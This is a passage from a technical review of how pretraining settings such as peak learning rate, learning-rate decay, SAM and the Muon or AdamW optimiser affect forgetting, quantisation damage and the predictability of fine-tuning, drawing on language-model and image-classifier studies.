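Base models with different weights produce different gradients, so the same fine-tuning recipe moves them by different amounts and in different directions. Random noise avoids this problem. Watts and colleagues added noise to every layer, scaled to between 0.9 and 2.5 per cent of the size of its weights, and measured the rise in pretraining loss. The loss rose less in models trained with higher peak learning rates, shorter annealing or SAM.

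The pattern was similar for quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 for 4-bit weights). For 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantisation increased the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. At the largest token budgets, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM. Higher peak learning rates also made the increase smaller, up to the highest rate tried.

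A separate group, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), had already found the same effect of the learning rate in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They trained 160-million-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens and found less quantisation damage at higher peak rates. This held between rates of 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³ even at similar validation loss, so it was not just a sign of a weaker model. Sharpness and the trace of the Hessian were both lower at higher rates. Rounding moved the weights further in the models trained at higher rates, yet their loss rose less. The quadratic estimate predicts this if the lower curvature more than offsets the larger change in the weights.

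Raising the learning rate in such a sweep also strengthens weight decay, because AdamW shrinks the weights at each step by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues varied weight decay on its own and found that increasing it also reduced quantisation damage, but by less than raising the learning rate did.

### The billion-parameter test

To test SAM on a larger model, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on another 50 billion, once with AdamW and once with SAM, using the same learning-rate schedule. They then fine-tuned both models on four datasets and measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on ten benchmarks. The SAM model started with a slightly lower average score (42.9 against 43.2), but forgot 31 per cent less after fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics problems), 22 per cent less on StackMathQA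 and 35 per cent less on Tülu-3.

The paper contradicts itself about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. The results section says the SAM model is more robust on all four datasets, but the conclusion says SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The paper gives no percentage for MusicPile, and the headline result on Watts and colleagues' project page omits it, so it is safer to count improvements on three of the four datasets. MusicPile was one of the datasets where SAM helped most in the 60-million-parameter models, so SAM's benefit on a given dataset may not carry over to larger models.

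Under 4-bit quantisation, the average score fell to 38.9 with AdamW and 40.6 with SAM. The reported 40 per cent reduction in damage comes from this comparison. Most of the difference is due to one benchmark, GSM8K, where the AdamW model dropped from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Without GSM8K, the paper's method of calculation gives a reduction of about 17 per cent.

This experiment extends the evidence on flatness to a model of useful size, but not the evidence on learning rates, because both runs used the same learning rate. The largest base models in the fine-tuning sweep over peak learning rates had only 60 million parameters.

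### How well the quadratic estimate held

Watts and colleagues tested the quadratic estimate of forgetting on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder, using the actual update from each run. The estimate was usually too high. It was close for models with little pretraining and for low fine-tuning learning rates, but the error became large as either increased. The estimate was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models, and among AdamW models it was most accurate for those with the highest peak learning rates.

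Such an estimate is too high if the loss has less curvature further from the base model's weights, or if the slope it ignores is negative. In both cases, it is most accurate for the flattest models and overestimates the damage to sharper ones, so it ranks the base models correctly but exaggerates how much better the flat ones are.

As expected, at a fixed fine-tuning learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, the curvature along the update fell with every increase in the peak pretraining learning rate, and it was lower with SAM than with AdamW. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss around the base model rather than by shortening the update. The noise experiments support this because the size of the change in them was fixed in advance.

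### Muon, AdamW and the amount of data

Besides learning rate and SAM, the choice of optimizer affects forgetting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, using models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss. It also gave the better frontier with little pretraining data, but beyond a certain amount of data AdamW's frontier was better.

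The table shows the number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW moved ahead on each fine-tuning dataset. Alpaca is a set of instructions with example answers.

| Parameters | Alpaca | GSM8K | MusicPile | StackMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

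A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. The 600-million-parameter models reached the crossover at or below that ratio on every dataset, and developers often train far beyond it. As model size increased, Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrank and its extra forgetting grew. Li and colleagues also tried mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and penalising changes to weights that mattered for pretraining. Both methods reduced forgetting and sometimes delayed the crossover, but AdamW still did better at large budgets in nearly every case.

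Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that Muon models did better on new tasks after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attribute this to a small data budget. That may not be the whole explanation, because Ruan's language models, with 124 and 354 million parameters, were trained on at least 40 tokens per parameter, about where the crossover falls in the table. Ruan's comparison also measures performance on the new task, whereas a frontier also includes what the model has lost.

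Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found that small models forgot least, for the same amount learned, when fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in models pretrained with AdamW, but neither AdamW nor Muon was consistently better for fine-tuning the models they pretrained with Muon.

### A measurement that predicts tolerance to noise

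Li and colleagues also looked for a measurable property of the base model that would show how fragile it is. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the correct token's logit minus the average of the other logits, divided by the standard deviation of those other logits. If the correct token's logit is 12 and the others average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio is 4. When the ratio is high, it takes a large disturbance to raise a wrong token's logit above the correct one's.

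For each of 72 base models, they computed the median ratio over correctly predicted tokens and measured how much random weight noise the model could take before its loss rose by 0.05. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 overall, at least 0.87 among AdamW models, and at least 0.92 among Muon models. The ratio is therefore a promising way to forecast fragility before fine-tuning, although the correlation is with noise tolerance, not forgetting.

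The ratio is less reliable for comparing optimisers. AdamW models tolerated more noise than Muon models at every combination of model size and data budget, including the small budgets at which Muon had the higher ratio. In the theory behind the ratio, Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified memory model after one training step, plain gradient descent eventually has a higher ratio than Muon as the number of stored facts grows. But when they replaced gradient descent with a stand-in for AdamW, its ratio stayed below Muon's even at the largest budget they ran.

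These results show that a lower pretraining loss does not guarantee less forgetting. We cannot conclude from them that Muon is more fragile because it trains closer to a boundary, since the two optimisers' distances from the boundary are not comparable.

### Spread and safety behaviour

These experiments measure average forgetting, but hardly measure how much near-identical fine-tuning runs differ. A frontier keeps only the best results from a sweep, so it leaves out unlucky runs. By the earlier arithmetic, lower curvature should also narrow the absolute spread between seeds, but testing that would require fine-tuning each base model repeatedly with different seeds.

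*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combines seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds and measures how well each resulting model generalises. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 per cent of the variance. In a second test, with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, it accounted for 73.6 per cent. Most base models gave consistently good or consistently bad results, while the results of an intermediate group depended on the fine-tuning seed. The spread across fine-tuning seeds can therefore differ between base models trained with the same recipe.

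Strong effects of the pretraining seed are a particular problem for the billion-parameter test, which compares one AdamW run with one SAM run and lists a single seed. They matter less for the sweep over peak learning rates, because chance is unlikely to explain a steady trend across five rates and two schedules.

Watts and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured how well a model keeps what it learned in pretraining, but not how well it keeps its safety behaviour. A model learns much of its refusal behaviour after pretraining, so a flat pretraining loss around the base model does not guarantee that refusals will survive another round of fine-tuning. Safety behaviour can also vary enough between seeds to matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores for groups of five models fine-tuned identically except for the seed. The widest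 range within a group was 0.73 to 0.82, for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Repeating that test on base models pretrained at different peak learning rates would show whether closeness to the learning-rate limit changes this spread.

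## Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining

Developers usually lower the learning rate before pretraining ends, either gradually (often along a cosine curve) or in a short final phase, because this reduces the base model's loss. But a shorter decay led to less forgetting in the experiments by Watts and colleagues. This decay may also help explain catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining improves a base model but makes its fine-tuned version worse.

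### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with preferred answers, using the best learning rate for that checkpoint. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It did no better than the fine-tuned checkpoint from halfway through pretraining, at 1.5 trillion tokens.

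They saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that larger models avoid the decline, because it began in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as training length, because the rate falls during the run. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained new models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Models with more pretraining lost more performance when the researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and also when they fine-tuned all the models at a fixed learning rate. How far fine-tuning moved the weights depended mainly on that rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining,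 so updates of about the same size did more damage to the longer-trained models. Even when the fine-tuning rate was tuned for the new task, more pretraining eventually led to worse performance on pretraining text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

A small linear model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a network that multiplies two d × d weight matrices and learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But the feature also gives noise something new to disturb: if every weight receives noise of variance γ², the expected loss rises by 2dγ²σ. The net change is

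(2dγ² − σ)σ

With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the disturbed network's loss by 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Once only features weaker than 0.2 remain, learning each one harms the disturbed network even though it improves the undisturbed one.

### What changes when the decay begins

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, put the effect down to learning-rate decay. Computing Hessian eigenvalues for models with billions of parameters takes too much computation, so they used a proxy for sharpness. They added a tiny random number to every weight and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved:

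estimated sharpness = average of KL(predictions with noise, predictions without noise)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For small noise, this average reflects curvature over all directions, so it is closer to the trace of the Hessian than to its largest eigenvalue. Rofin and colleagues tested the proxy on checkpoints of Pythia-14m, which is small enough to calculate sharpness exactly, and found that it followed the true sharpness closely through pretraining. Because they used the same noise size for every model, the proxy is better for following one model over time than for comparing models.

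Sharpness rose during pretraining in the five publicly documented language models tested. The most informative were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run. In both models, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to decay.

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from across pretraining for 500 steps and measured the drop in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, accuracy dropped more for later checkpoints. In SmolLM3, the drop increased sharply where the pretraining learning rate began to decay.

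They also measured feature drift, or how much fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations. They ran the same text through the base and fine-tuned models, found the directions in which each model's activations varied most at a given layer, and calculated the average angle between the two sets of directions, which is zero for identical models. In the four layers of SmolLM3 that they plotted, the angle was steady across checkpoints from the constant phase, then rose sharply during the decay.

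The timing strongly suggests that decay causes the sharpening, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Proving causation would require retraining part of a model with a different schedule. Developers also tend to change other things when they lower the learning rate. In OLMo 2, for example, the final steep decay coincides with a switch to higher-quality data.

### Why a high fine-tuning rate acts like a sharp base model

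Rofin and colleagues compared fine-tuning learning rates on four models with about a billion parameters each. When two copies of a model had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, the one fine-tuned at the higher rate had forgotten more and its features had drifted further. To find out why, they measured the loss and the feature angle at points along each of the first 100 steps of fine-tuning OLMo-1B. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss improved less with each further bit of movement. A longer step therefore causes more drift per unit of loss reduction.

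In the one-dimensional valley, greater sharpness makes the weights move further relative to the share of excess loss removed. With learning rate η and curvature h, a step that starts at distance x from the bottom moves the weights by ηhx and removes a share ηh(2 − ηh) of the excess loss. If ηh = 0.2, the step covers 0.2x and removes 36 per cent. If ηh = 1.6, it covers 1.6x and removes 64 per cent, which is 4.5 times as much movement relative to the share removed. Both quantities depend on the learning rate and curvature only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect.

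In this valley, the extra movement doesn't change where a stable run ends, because there is only one bottom. But a large network has many sets of weights that fit the fine-tuning data, and a run that takes large steps can settle on one further from where it began. Rofin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy regression network with 100 features. The network's starting weights used one set of features, and the fine-tuning task used a partly different set. All the runs fitted the new data, but those with large steps erased more of the old features that the new task didn't need, as did those that spent longer in sharp regions.

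They then repeated the step-by-step measurements on OLMo-1B, this time fixing the fine-tuning learning rate and varying the base checkpoint. Checkpoints from later in pretraining, which were sharper, overshot more often and drifted faster, as a single checkpoint did at a higher learning rate.

### Pretraining without decay

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of learning rate decay with an experiment instead of relying on correlations. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens and models with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, all at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. For one model of each size, they kept the rate at its peak until the end. For the others, they lowered it to a tenth of the peak or to zero, either linearly, along a cosine curve or over the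 last quarter of training. They then fine-tuned every model on the Tülu-3 instruction data at a range of learning rates and kept the best result for each model.

Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate models had the highest loss, at 2.431 against 2.360 for the best decayed model at 1 billion parameters, and 2.119 against 1.992 at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, they had the highest average score on three benchmarks, at 54.4 against 54.1 at 1 billion parameters and 55.0 against 53.9 at 8 billion. The decayed models ended pretraining with a Hessian trace two to three times as large as that of the constant-rate models.

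These margins are small, and each schedule has only one pretraining run per size. The constant-rate models also scored about a point lower than the best decayed model on MMLU, and their lead came from AlpacaEval and a test of truthfulness. Across the 1-billion-parameter models, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.709, which with only seven schedules falls just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The advantage did recur in other settings, at 0.7 points after 2 trillion tokens of pretraining at 1 billion parameters and between 0.8 and 1.4 points in three experiments that added a midtraining stage.

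Midtraining also gives the cleanest comparison, because two of the 8-billion-parameter models differed in training only in whether the learning rate decayed during that stage. They had the same constant-rate pretraining and the same midtraining data, and the best fine-tuning rate for both was 10⁻⁶.

| Rate in midtraining | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | DROP before | DROP after | AlpacaEval after | MMLU after |
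|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 52.8 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 36.4 | 64.1 | 42.9 |
| Decayed to zero | 53.9 | 34.5 | 50.6 | 32.6 | 68.6 | 44.3 |

"Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and DROP tests reading comprehension that involves counting and arithmetic. The GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples before fine-tuning and one afterwards, so it is easier to compare the two models with each other than to compare either with its own earlier score. The decayed model started slightly ahead on GSM8K and finished 20 points behind. It also lost more on DROP, but it did better on AlpacaEval and MMLU. At 1 billion parameters, the GSM8K gap after fine-tuning was under two points. A 20-point difference at such a low fine-tuning learning rate is surprising enough that the experiment needs repeating with other seeds.

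The results from Yano and colleagues are fair evidence that learning rate decay itself makes a base model sharper, but weaker evidence that it makes the fine-tuned model worse.

### The same jump under quantisation

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded the weights of hundreds of public checkpoints to 3 or 4 bits to measure how quantisation damage changed over whole training runs. In SmolLM3, the damage rose early in training, stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then spiked as the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew slowly during the gradual cosine decay and sharply during the steep decay that followed.

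Earlier researchers had attributed such damage to the amount of training data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, then lowering the rate separately from six points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. All six resulting models suffered similar damage from 4-bit rounding, even though the last had seen about eight times as much data as the first. When the team instead used a separate cosine schedule for each training length, longer runs suffered more damage.

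They also tracked the 25 largest Hessian eigenvalues. Early in the constant phase only the largest one rose, but during the decay all 25 did. If many directions become steeper, a much wider range of changes to the weights will do damage.

### Limited capacity as a rival explanation

Because a model has a fixed number of weights, the more it has learned from pretraining data, the more it may have to overwrite to learn something new. If so, its fragility should increase with how much it has learned, regardless of its learning rate schedule.

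The jump at the start of the decay doesn't rule this out, because the loss also falls quickly at that point, so the model becomes sharper and learns more at the same time. Comparisons that hold learning fixed give better evidence that capacity isn't the whole explanation. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to the same loss at different learning rates and found different amounts of forgetting. Watts and colleagues found that models trained with SAM forgot less than AdamW models with equal pretraining loss.

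Decay alone doesn't fully explain the sensitivity either. The small models trained by Springer and colleagues all finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more data were more sensitive. Ending at the same rate doesn't fully control for decay, because a cosine schedule stretches with the run. A model trained on 128 billion tokens takes 32 times as many steps at low rates as one trained on 4 billion, so it has more time to sharpen. But Springer and colleagues' linear network grows more sensitive even without a learning-rate schedule. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated their comparison with a 70-million-parameter model, quantisation damage still grew with training length under a constant rate with late decay, though more slowly than under a cosine schedule. This fits the capacity explanation, since a model that small has less room for the same data.

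Sharpness at the base model's weights may also be too local a measure. In three of Springer and colleagues' small models, the actual loss along the path from base to fine-tuned weights was much higher than the quadratic estimate. Watts and colleagues, who used different fine-tuning data, found that it was lower than the estimate in most of their runs. The two groups agree only that the estimate becomes unreliable for large updates. Overall, learning rate decay looks like a major cause of fragility, and more training seems to add to it in small or heavily trained models.

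### Reasons to keep the decay

A lower pretraining loss is a real benefit. In the 8-billion-parameter models, skipping the decay raised the loss by 0.127, which lowers the geometric average probability of the correct token by about 12 per cent. Anyone who uses the base model directly, or fine-tunes it very gently, has the higher loss and gets little in return.

Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate is another remedy. Springer and colleagues found that it can delay or prevent overtraining, but often with worse performance on the new task. They fine-tuned for at most four passes over the data, which leaves a model little time to learn the task at a low rate. Rofin and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 steps, and models trained at lower rates still forgot less at equal fine-tuning loss, so part of the drawback is extra computation rather than a worse result. They recommend using the lowest fine-tuning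 rate that learns the new task acceptably, and moving the decay from pretraining to the fine-tuning stages. Developers who release a model's weights can't choose the rate that others use, so the sharpness of the released model matters more. Yano and colleagues suggest releasing models whose learning rate has not been decayed.

Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints is a possible compromise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did this during a run with a constant learning rate, and the averaged model had a lower loss than the latest checkpoint, though not as low as a decayed one. After the weights were rounded to 3 bits, the averaged model beat every decayed version. They didn't test whether it also holds up better under fine-tuning.

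Stronger weight decay during pretraining may also help. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes nine one-billion-parameter models pretrained with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay improved results after fine-tuning, and the model that was best before fine-tuning was not always the best after it.

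### Further from the edge and easier to disturb

These studies concern the average shift and the quality of the fine-tuned model. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs for some of their results, but they didn't examine whether the runs spread out more as pretraining went on. Kwok and colleagues found higher loss barriers between fine-tuned models after longer pretraining, which suggests that the runs might spread out more, but they didn't isolate the effect of learning rate decay.

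The evidence on the average shift goes against the hypothesis. Lowering the learning rate usually moves training away from the edge of stability, but it leaves sharper weights, which later training disturbs more.

Suppose a model's sharpness has reached the stability limit of 2/r at learning rate r, and then grows 2.5 times while the learning rate falls to a tenth of r. At the end of pretraining, its sharpness is a quarter of the new limit. If fine-tuning then uses a learning rate of 0.5r, this model starts above the limit for that rate, while a copy that skipped the decay starts at half of it. A developer who judged robustness by distance from the limit at the end of pretraining would choose the decayed model, even though it is the one that starts fine-tuning above the limit.

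## Image classifiers trained just above and below the convergence threshold

In a direct test of the hypothesis, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, 2024) trained small image classifiers at many fixed learning rates on both sides of the convergence threshold, then fine-tuned each one in several ways and compared the results. The convergence threshold is the learning rate above which a network trained at a constant rate can no longer fit its training data. Networks trained just above the threshold, unlike those trained well above it, gave nearly the same result at every fine-tuning learning rate.

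### Holding the step size constant

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so the output depends only on the direction of those weights. Their length still affects how fast training changes that direction. Doubling their length halves the gradient, and a step of a given size turns the longer vector through only half the angle, so the same learning rate η turns the weights a quarter as far. The effective learning rate is therefore η divided by the squared length of the weights, and it drifts during ordinary training as that length changes.

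Sadrtdinov and colleagues removed this drift. In ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, they froze the last layer and the adjustable parts of the normalisation layers, so that the output depended only on the direction of the remaining weights. After every step they rescaled those weights to a fixed total length, which kept them on the surface of a sphere. The weights of individual layers could still grow or shrink relative to one another, but the overall effective learning rate stayed constant.

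They trained this network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 200 epochs (passes through the data) at each of many learning rates. They then trained copies of each resulting network for another 200 epochs at several rates low enough for convergence. This second stage used the same photographs, so it tests how a network responds to a new learning rate but not to a new task.

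### Three learning-rate regimes

Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, had already described how training behaves at different constant learning rates. At low rates the training loss keeps falling towards its minimum, which they call convergence. At medium rates the loss settles well above the minimum while the weights keep bouncing around, which they call chaotic equilibrium. At the highest rates training diverges, and the network does no better than random guessing.

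They explain the first boundary with a model that has two weights, x and y, and the loss αx²/(x² + y²). On a circle of radius 1 this equals α sin²φ, where φ is the angle from the minimum. The curvature at the minimum is 2α, so the usual stability limit of 2/η puts the threshold at η = 1/α. Above the threshold, the loss settles at

½(α − 1/η)

With α = 1, training converges at a learning rate of 0.8. The loss settles at 0.1 with a rate of 1.25 and at 0.4 with a rate of 5. At very high rates, the loss approaches 0.5, the average loss of random points on the circle.

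The switch is more abrupt in real networks. Kodryan and colleagues measured sharpness by the average size of the gradient on small batches, and found that it peaked at the transition between convergence and chaotic equilibrium. They suggest that a network must pass through a sharp region to reach a low loss, and that it can do so only if its training steps are small enough.

The convergence threshold differs from the edge of stability, since a network can train with its sharpness at 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and still converge. The threshold also depends on how long training lasts. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 epochs, networks converged at some learning rates slightly above the 200-epoch threshold, but the time required rose steeply with the learning rate. They therefore treat the threshold as a narrow zone.

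### Results on each side of the threshold

For each first-stage learning rate, the researchers compared the copies fine-tuned at the lowest and highest learning rates. They measured the angle between the two copies' weights, which is zero for identical directions and about 90 degrees for unrelated ones. They also measured the barrier between the copies, using classification error instead of loss.

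| First-stage rate | Test accuracy after fine-tuning | Angle between the copies | Barrier in training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | Unchanged at low rates, better at the highest | Large | High |
| Just below | Unchanged | Small | Near zero |
| Just above | Best of all, and the same at every rate | Small | Near zero |
| Well above | Worse, and different at different rates | Grows quickly | Rises |
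| Divergent | Better than training from scratch, if the fine-tuning rate is low | Near 90 degrees | Near the error of random guessing |

A network trained below the threshold has already settled in a minimum, and fine-tuning at the same or a lower learning rate leaves it there. A higher rate can catapult it into a different minimum, but *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization* (Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy et al., 2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that this happens only when the new rate is substantially higher. The network then ends up about as accurate as one trained from scratch at the higher rate, so the first stage has not helped.

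Just above the threshold, the first stage of training stops at a loss still some way above the minimum. Fine-tuning then improves the network considerably, and by the same amount at every learning rate tested. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that the weights had been bouncing between the walls of a bowl with only good solutions at the bottom. The fine-tuned networks were more accurate than any trained at a constant learning rate below the threshold.

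Well above the threshold, the weights range over a much larger area with many different minima, and the fine-tuning rate affects which one they reach. Lobacheva and colleagues found that fine-tuning from there gave worse results than training from scratch at the same low rate. The barrier in test error mostly stayed low even where the barrier in training error rose, possibly because one of the two copies already had a high test error.

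### Why closeness alone predicts little

The fine-tuned copies agreed most at learning rates near the threshold and less at learning rates further away in either direction. If training near a boundary made a network erratic, the copies should have disagreed most near the threshold.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which side of the threshold a network was trained on. When fine-tuned at a low learning rate, a network trained just below the threshold barely changes. One trained just above it changes a lot but ends up in the same place each time, so the results are still predictable. Further from the threshold, the risk is raising the learning rate too much for networks trained below it, and lowering the rate too suddenly for those trained above it.

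Reducing the learning rate more gradually removes most of that second risk. Sadrtdinov and colleagues took networks trained well above the threshold and trained them for 200 epochs at a rate just above it, then fine-tuned them at a low rate. This almost restored the best accuracy. Kodryan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, lowering the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve over 200 epochs. Starting rates between 0.02 and 0.5 gave flatter and more accurate networks than lower or higher ones. Spending enough time just above the threshold before converging seems to matter much more than how high the rate was at the start.

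The study has two weaknesses as evidence on predictability. First, Sadrtdinov and colleagues drew the line between "just above" and "well above" the threshold where results stopped being consistently good, so the consistency of results just above it is partly true by definition. The study does show that such a band exists and that it begins at the threshold. Second, they compared copies fine-tuned at different learning rates, not with different seeds. Agreement across learning rates makes a wide spread between seeds less likely but doesn't rule it out.

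### What the first stage settles

The results may agree because the first stage of training already determines which features of the data the network relies on. To test this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues built an artificial task with 16 features, each enough on its own to give the right answer. Over 50 runs, networks trained at low learning rates used all the features weakly, while those trained just above the threshold concentrated on a few, and still did so after fine-tuning. At higher rates, the networks could no longer pick out useful features. ResNet-18 showed a similar pattern on photographs. Just above the threshold, it relied most on medium-scale detail, which is more useful for recognising objects than background colour is.

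Sharpness explains less here than it did for forgetting in language models. Fine-tuned networks with the same training loss and similar test error could differ almost twofold in sharpness, depending on the learning rate used in the first stage. Low sharpness may still protect a network when it is trained on a new task, but this study did not test that.

### Ordinary training and other networks

Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeated the experiment without the sphere, using momentum, weight decay and randomly cropped and flipped images. The best fine-tuned networks reached about 95 per cent accuracy, matching a standard learning-rate schedule. Copies again agreed just above the threshold and separated well above it, on CIFAR-10 and on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

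The lower side of the threshold was less clear. The altered images were harder to fit, so networks trained at low learning rates had not fully converged, and even gentle fine-tuning improved them. There was no sharp change to mark the threshold, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues placed it roughly at the rate that gave the best accuracy before fine-tuning. The divergent regime disappeared because very high rates made the unnormalised weights overflow.

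The pattern was also weaker in some other networks. In a three-layer convolutional network, training just above the threshold helped less, and training well above it did almost no harm. A vision transformer trained with Adam showed the same trends as ResNet-18, though training just above the threshold helped slightly less. On the artificial task, some barriers appeared even just above the threshold, but they were much higher further above it.

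### Later evidence

No later study appears to repeat the whole experiment, but several support parts of it. The work on merging mentioned earlier, *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, also found a best level in the middle, this time of training noise, measured as

η / (B(1 − μ))

where B is the batch size and μ the momentum. With batches of 16 images, raising the learning rate made averaging two networks less useful. With batches of 128 or 256, it made averaging more useful. A learning rate can therefore be too high at one batch size and too low at another, and a boundary expressed as a learning rate holds only for the batch size at which someone measured it.

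However, two networks can merge successfully without being nearly the same. As the noise increased towards the best level, the networks' internal features became less alike, and this diversity was part of what made averaging useful. The merging results therefore support a non-monotonic effect of training noise, but not the finding that fine-tuned copies all reach the same solution.

Two other studies looked at sensitivity within a training run. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), small networks learned fastest near the learning rate where runs from almost identical starting weights began to separate exponentially. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested a transformer at 56 learning rates, with three seeds each. The loss alternately rose and fell around its trend at the lowest rates and oscillated irregularly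 at higher ones. Training failed at 8 of the 56 rates for each seed.

Both results are compatible with predictable fine-tuning. Two runs can reach different loss basins during the first stage, and each can then give the same result however it is fine-tuned.

### Why language models may differ

The convergence regime exists only if a network can fit all its training data. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, trained a narrow and a wide version of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps. The wide version converged at low learning rates, but the narrow one could not fit every image, and its loss settled at a level that decreased smoothly with the learning rate, with no threshold. Large language models resemble the narrow network because their pretraining data far exceed what they can memorise, so their pretraining may have no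 convergence threshold.

Language models also see most of their pretraining text only once, which changes what counts as too high a learning rate. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse a linear model learning from an example that combines one informative direction with many irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant directions, each with a hundredth of the informative one's variance, the best learning rate for a single step is five times the rate at which repeated steps on that example would become unstable. On the training example, that single step leaves an error 81 times as large as always predicting zero would, but on new examples the error is only 9 per cent as large. A stability limit for repeated data can therefore be far too strict for a single pass.

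The noise in training may also matter less when data are not repeated. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that the extra noise from small batches did not lead to better solutions in single-pass training on images and text, although earlier work had found that it did over many passes. This weakens the case for expecting the same bowl in language models, but the finding concerns batch size, and raising the peak learning rate did have a lasting effect on forgetting in the language models that Watts and colleagues trained.

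A convergence threshold could still appear during fine-tuning when a large model makes several passes over a dataset small enough to memorise. Above that threshold, the weights would still be fluctuating when training ended, so the finished model could depend on the exact step at which the developer stopped.

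## Tiny perturbations at sensitive moments of training

Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared copies fine-tuned at different learning rates, so their experiment doesn't show how far apart two runs with the same settings can end up. Liu and colleagues tested this during pretraining by making tiny changes to otherwise identical runs. At some points in a run, a change of one part in 100,000 led to a model with nearly the same loss but noticeably different predictions.

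### One checkpoint, two copies

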